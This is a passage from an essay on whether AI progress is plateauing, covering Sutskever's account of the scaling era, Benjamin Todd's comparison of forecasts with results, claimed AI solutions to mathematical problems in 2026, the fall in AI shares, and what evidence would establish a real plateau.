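Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start his own company, had been a leading believer in scaling. In November 2025, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many ideas. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies enlarged a single recipe because this was a low-risk way to invest. He thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers", because text for pretraining is finite. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

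Sutskever's deeper concern was that models generalise much worse than people, which is close to what Marcus wrote in 2018. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who does well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. He thought models resembled the first student, because companies train them intensively on tasks like those in the benchmarks. This could explain why a model with excellent scores might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

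Headlines about the end of scaling followed. On 28 November, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and that progress would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The claim that something would be missing is hard to test unless he specifies what it is. He also has an interest in the argument, since his company has less compute than its largest competitors.

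The periods fit the history loosely. The Transformer and the first good diffusion models date from the years he assigns to research. But DeepMind used enormous compute on AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and researchers developed instruction tuning, latent diffusion and reasoning models during his age of scaling. His account is useful mainly as a reminder that in years without impressive products, researchers can still develop the methods that companies later scale up.

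### Forecasts against results

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with the results of the previous 18 months. Todd writes about AI and co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The superforecasters in the table have an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
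|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard maths benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
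| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than most and still much too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread low scores. When a score is growing by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, though it looks much smaller on a chart.

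The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026. This fits the earlier pattern, in which measured ability improved faster than expected but affected the wider economy slowly.

Todd's selection somewhat favours his conclusion. Forecasting panels choose questions that are easy to settle, so they often ask about benchmarks and rarely about vague product promises. Todd also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has reason to emphasise fast progress. However, he reports the questions on which he might have been too optimistic, such as a forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026, and the other forecasters had made their predictions in advance.

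### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Forecasters made their largest error about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. He notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress of this kind, a forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

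On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three preprints a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check.

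One would expect reasoning models to do best at mathematics, since a computer can often check the result. Their mathematical results are therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at work that is harder to judge. But Marcus argued in 2018 that deep learning would need quite different tools for open-ended inference, and finding a new proof is a demanding example of such inference.

### The fall in AI shares

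Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the weeks after these results. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% to 24,315. That was about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187.

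*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. Some also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. These are reasons to doubt future profits, but a technology can improve quickly while its owners lose money. That November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

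Investment had also fallen by more than a quarter in 2022, even as AI improved with the release of Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT. Share prices can fall after good results if investors had expected better ones. But if the 2026 drop in share prices lasts, companies may find it harder to borrow for new data centres, and slower growth in compute could slow progress some years later.

### What a real plateau would look like

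Someone who announces a plateau should name a measure that still has room to improve and a date by which it will have stopped rising. Models now solve nearly all of FrontierMath, so scores on it will flatten, as they did on ImageNet, but neither case is strong evidence about general ability.

One year of flat scores is not enough to establish a plateau. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by less than one point between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of February 2024. In April 2024 Marcus wrote that language models were reaching a point of diminishing returns, which fit the previous year's scores on this index. The best score rose by almost 20 points in the following twelve months. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so even the flat year may be partly measurement error.

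Epoch AI's forecasting test would need a small change to detect a lasting slowdown. Most of its eight curves can only rise at a steady or increasing rate, so the researchers would have to add one that levels off. If that curve predicted new results better than a straight line for about two years, on several unrelated measures, the case for a plateau would be strong. The measures should include tasks that companies have not singled out for training, because companies can keep raising scores on a few chosen tests after general progress has slowed.

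Compute would also have to keep growing for a plateau to show that the methods had reached a limit, as it would if scores barely moved while companies increased compute fivefold a year. If companies had run out of money for new chips, flat scores would mainly show a lack of investment. Scores from public models can also mislead when laboratories withhold their best systems, as Google did with Meena. In April 2026 none of Epoch AI's four measures showed a plateau. WeirdML, the only one that had not sped up, was still rising linearly.
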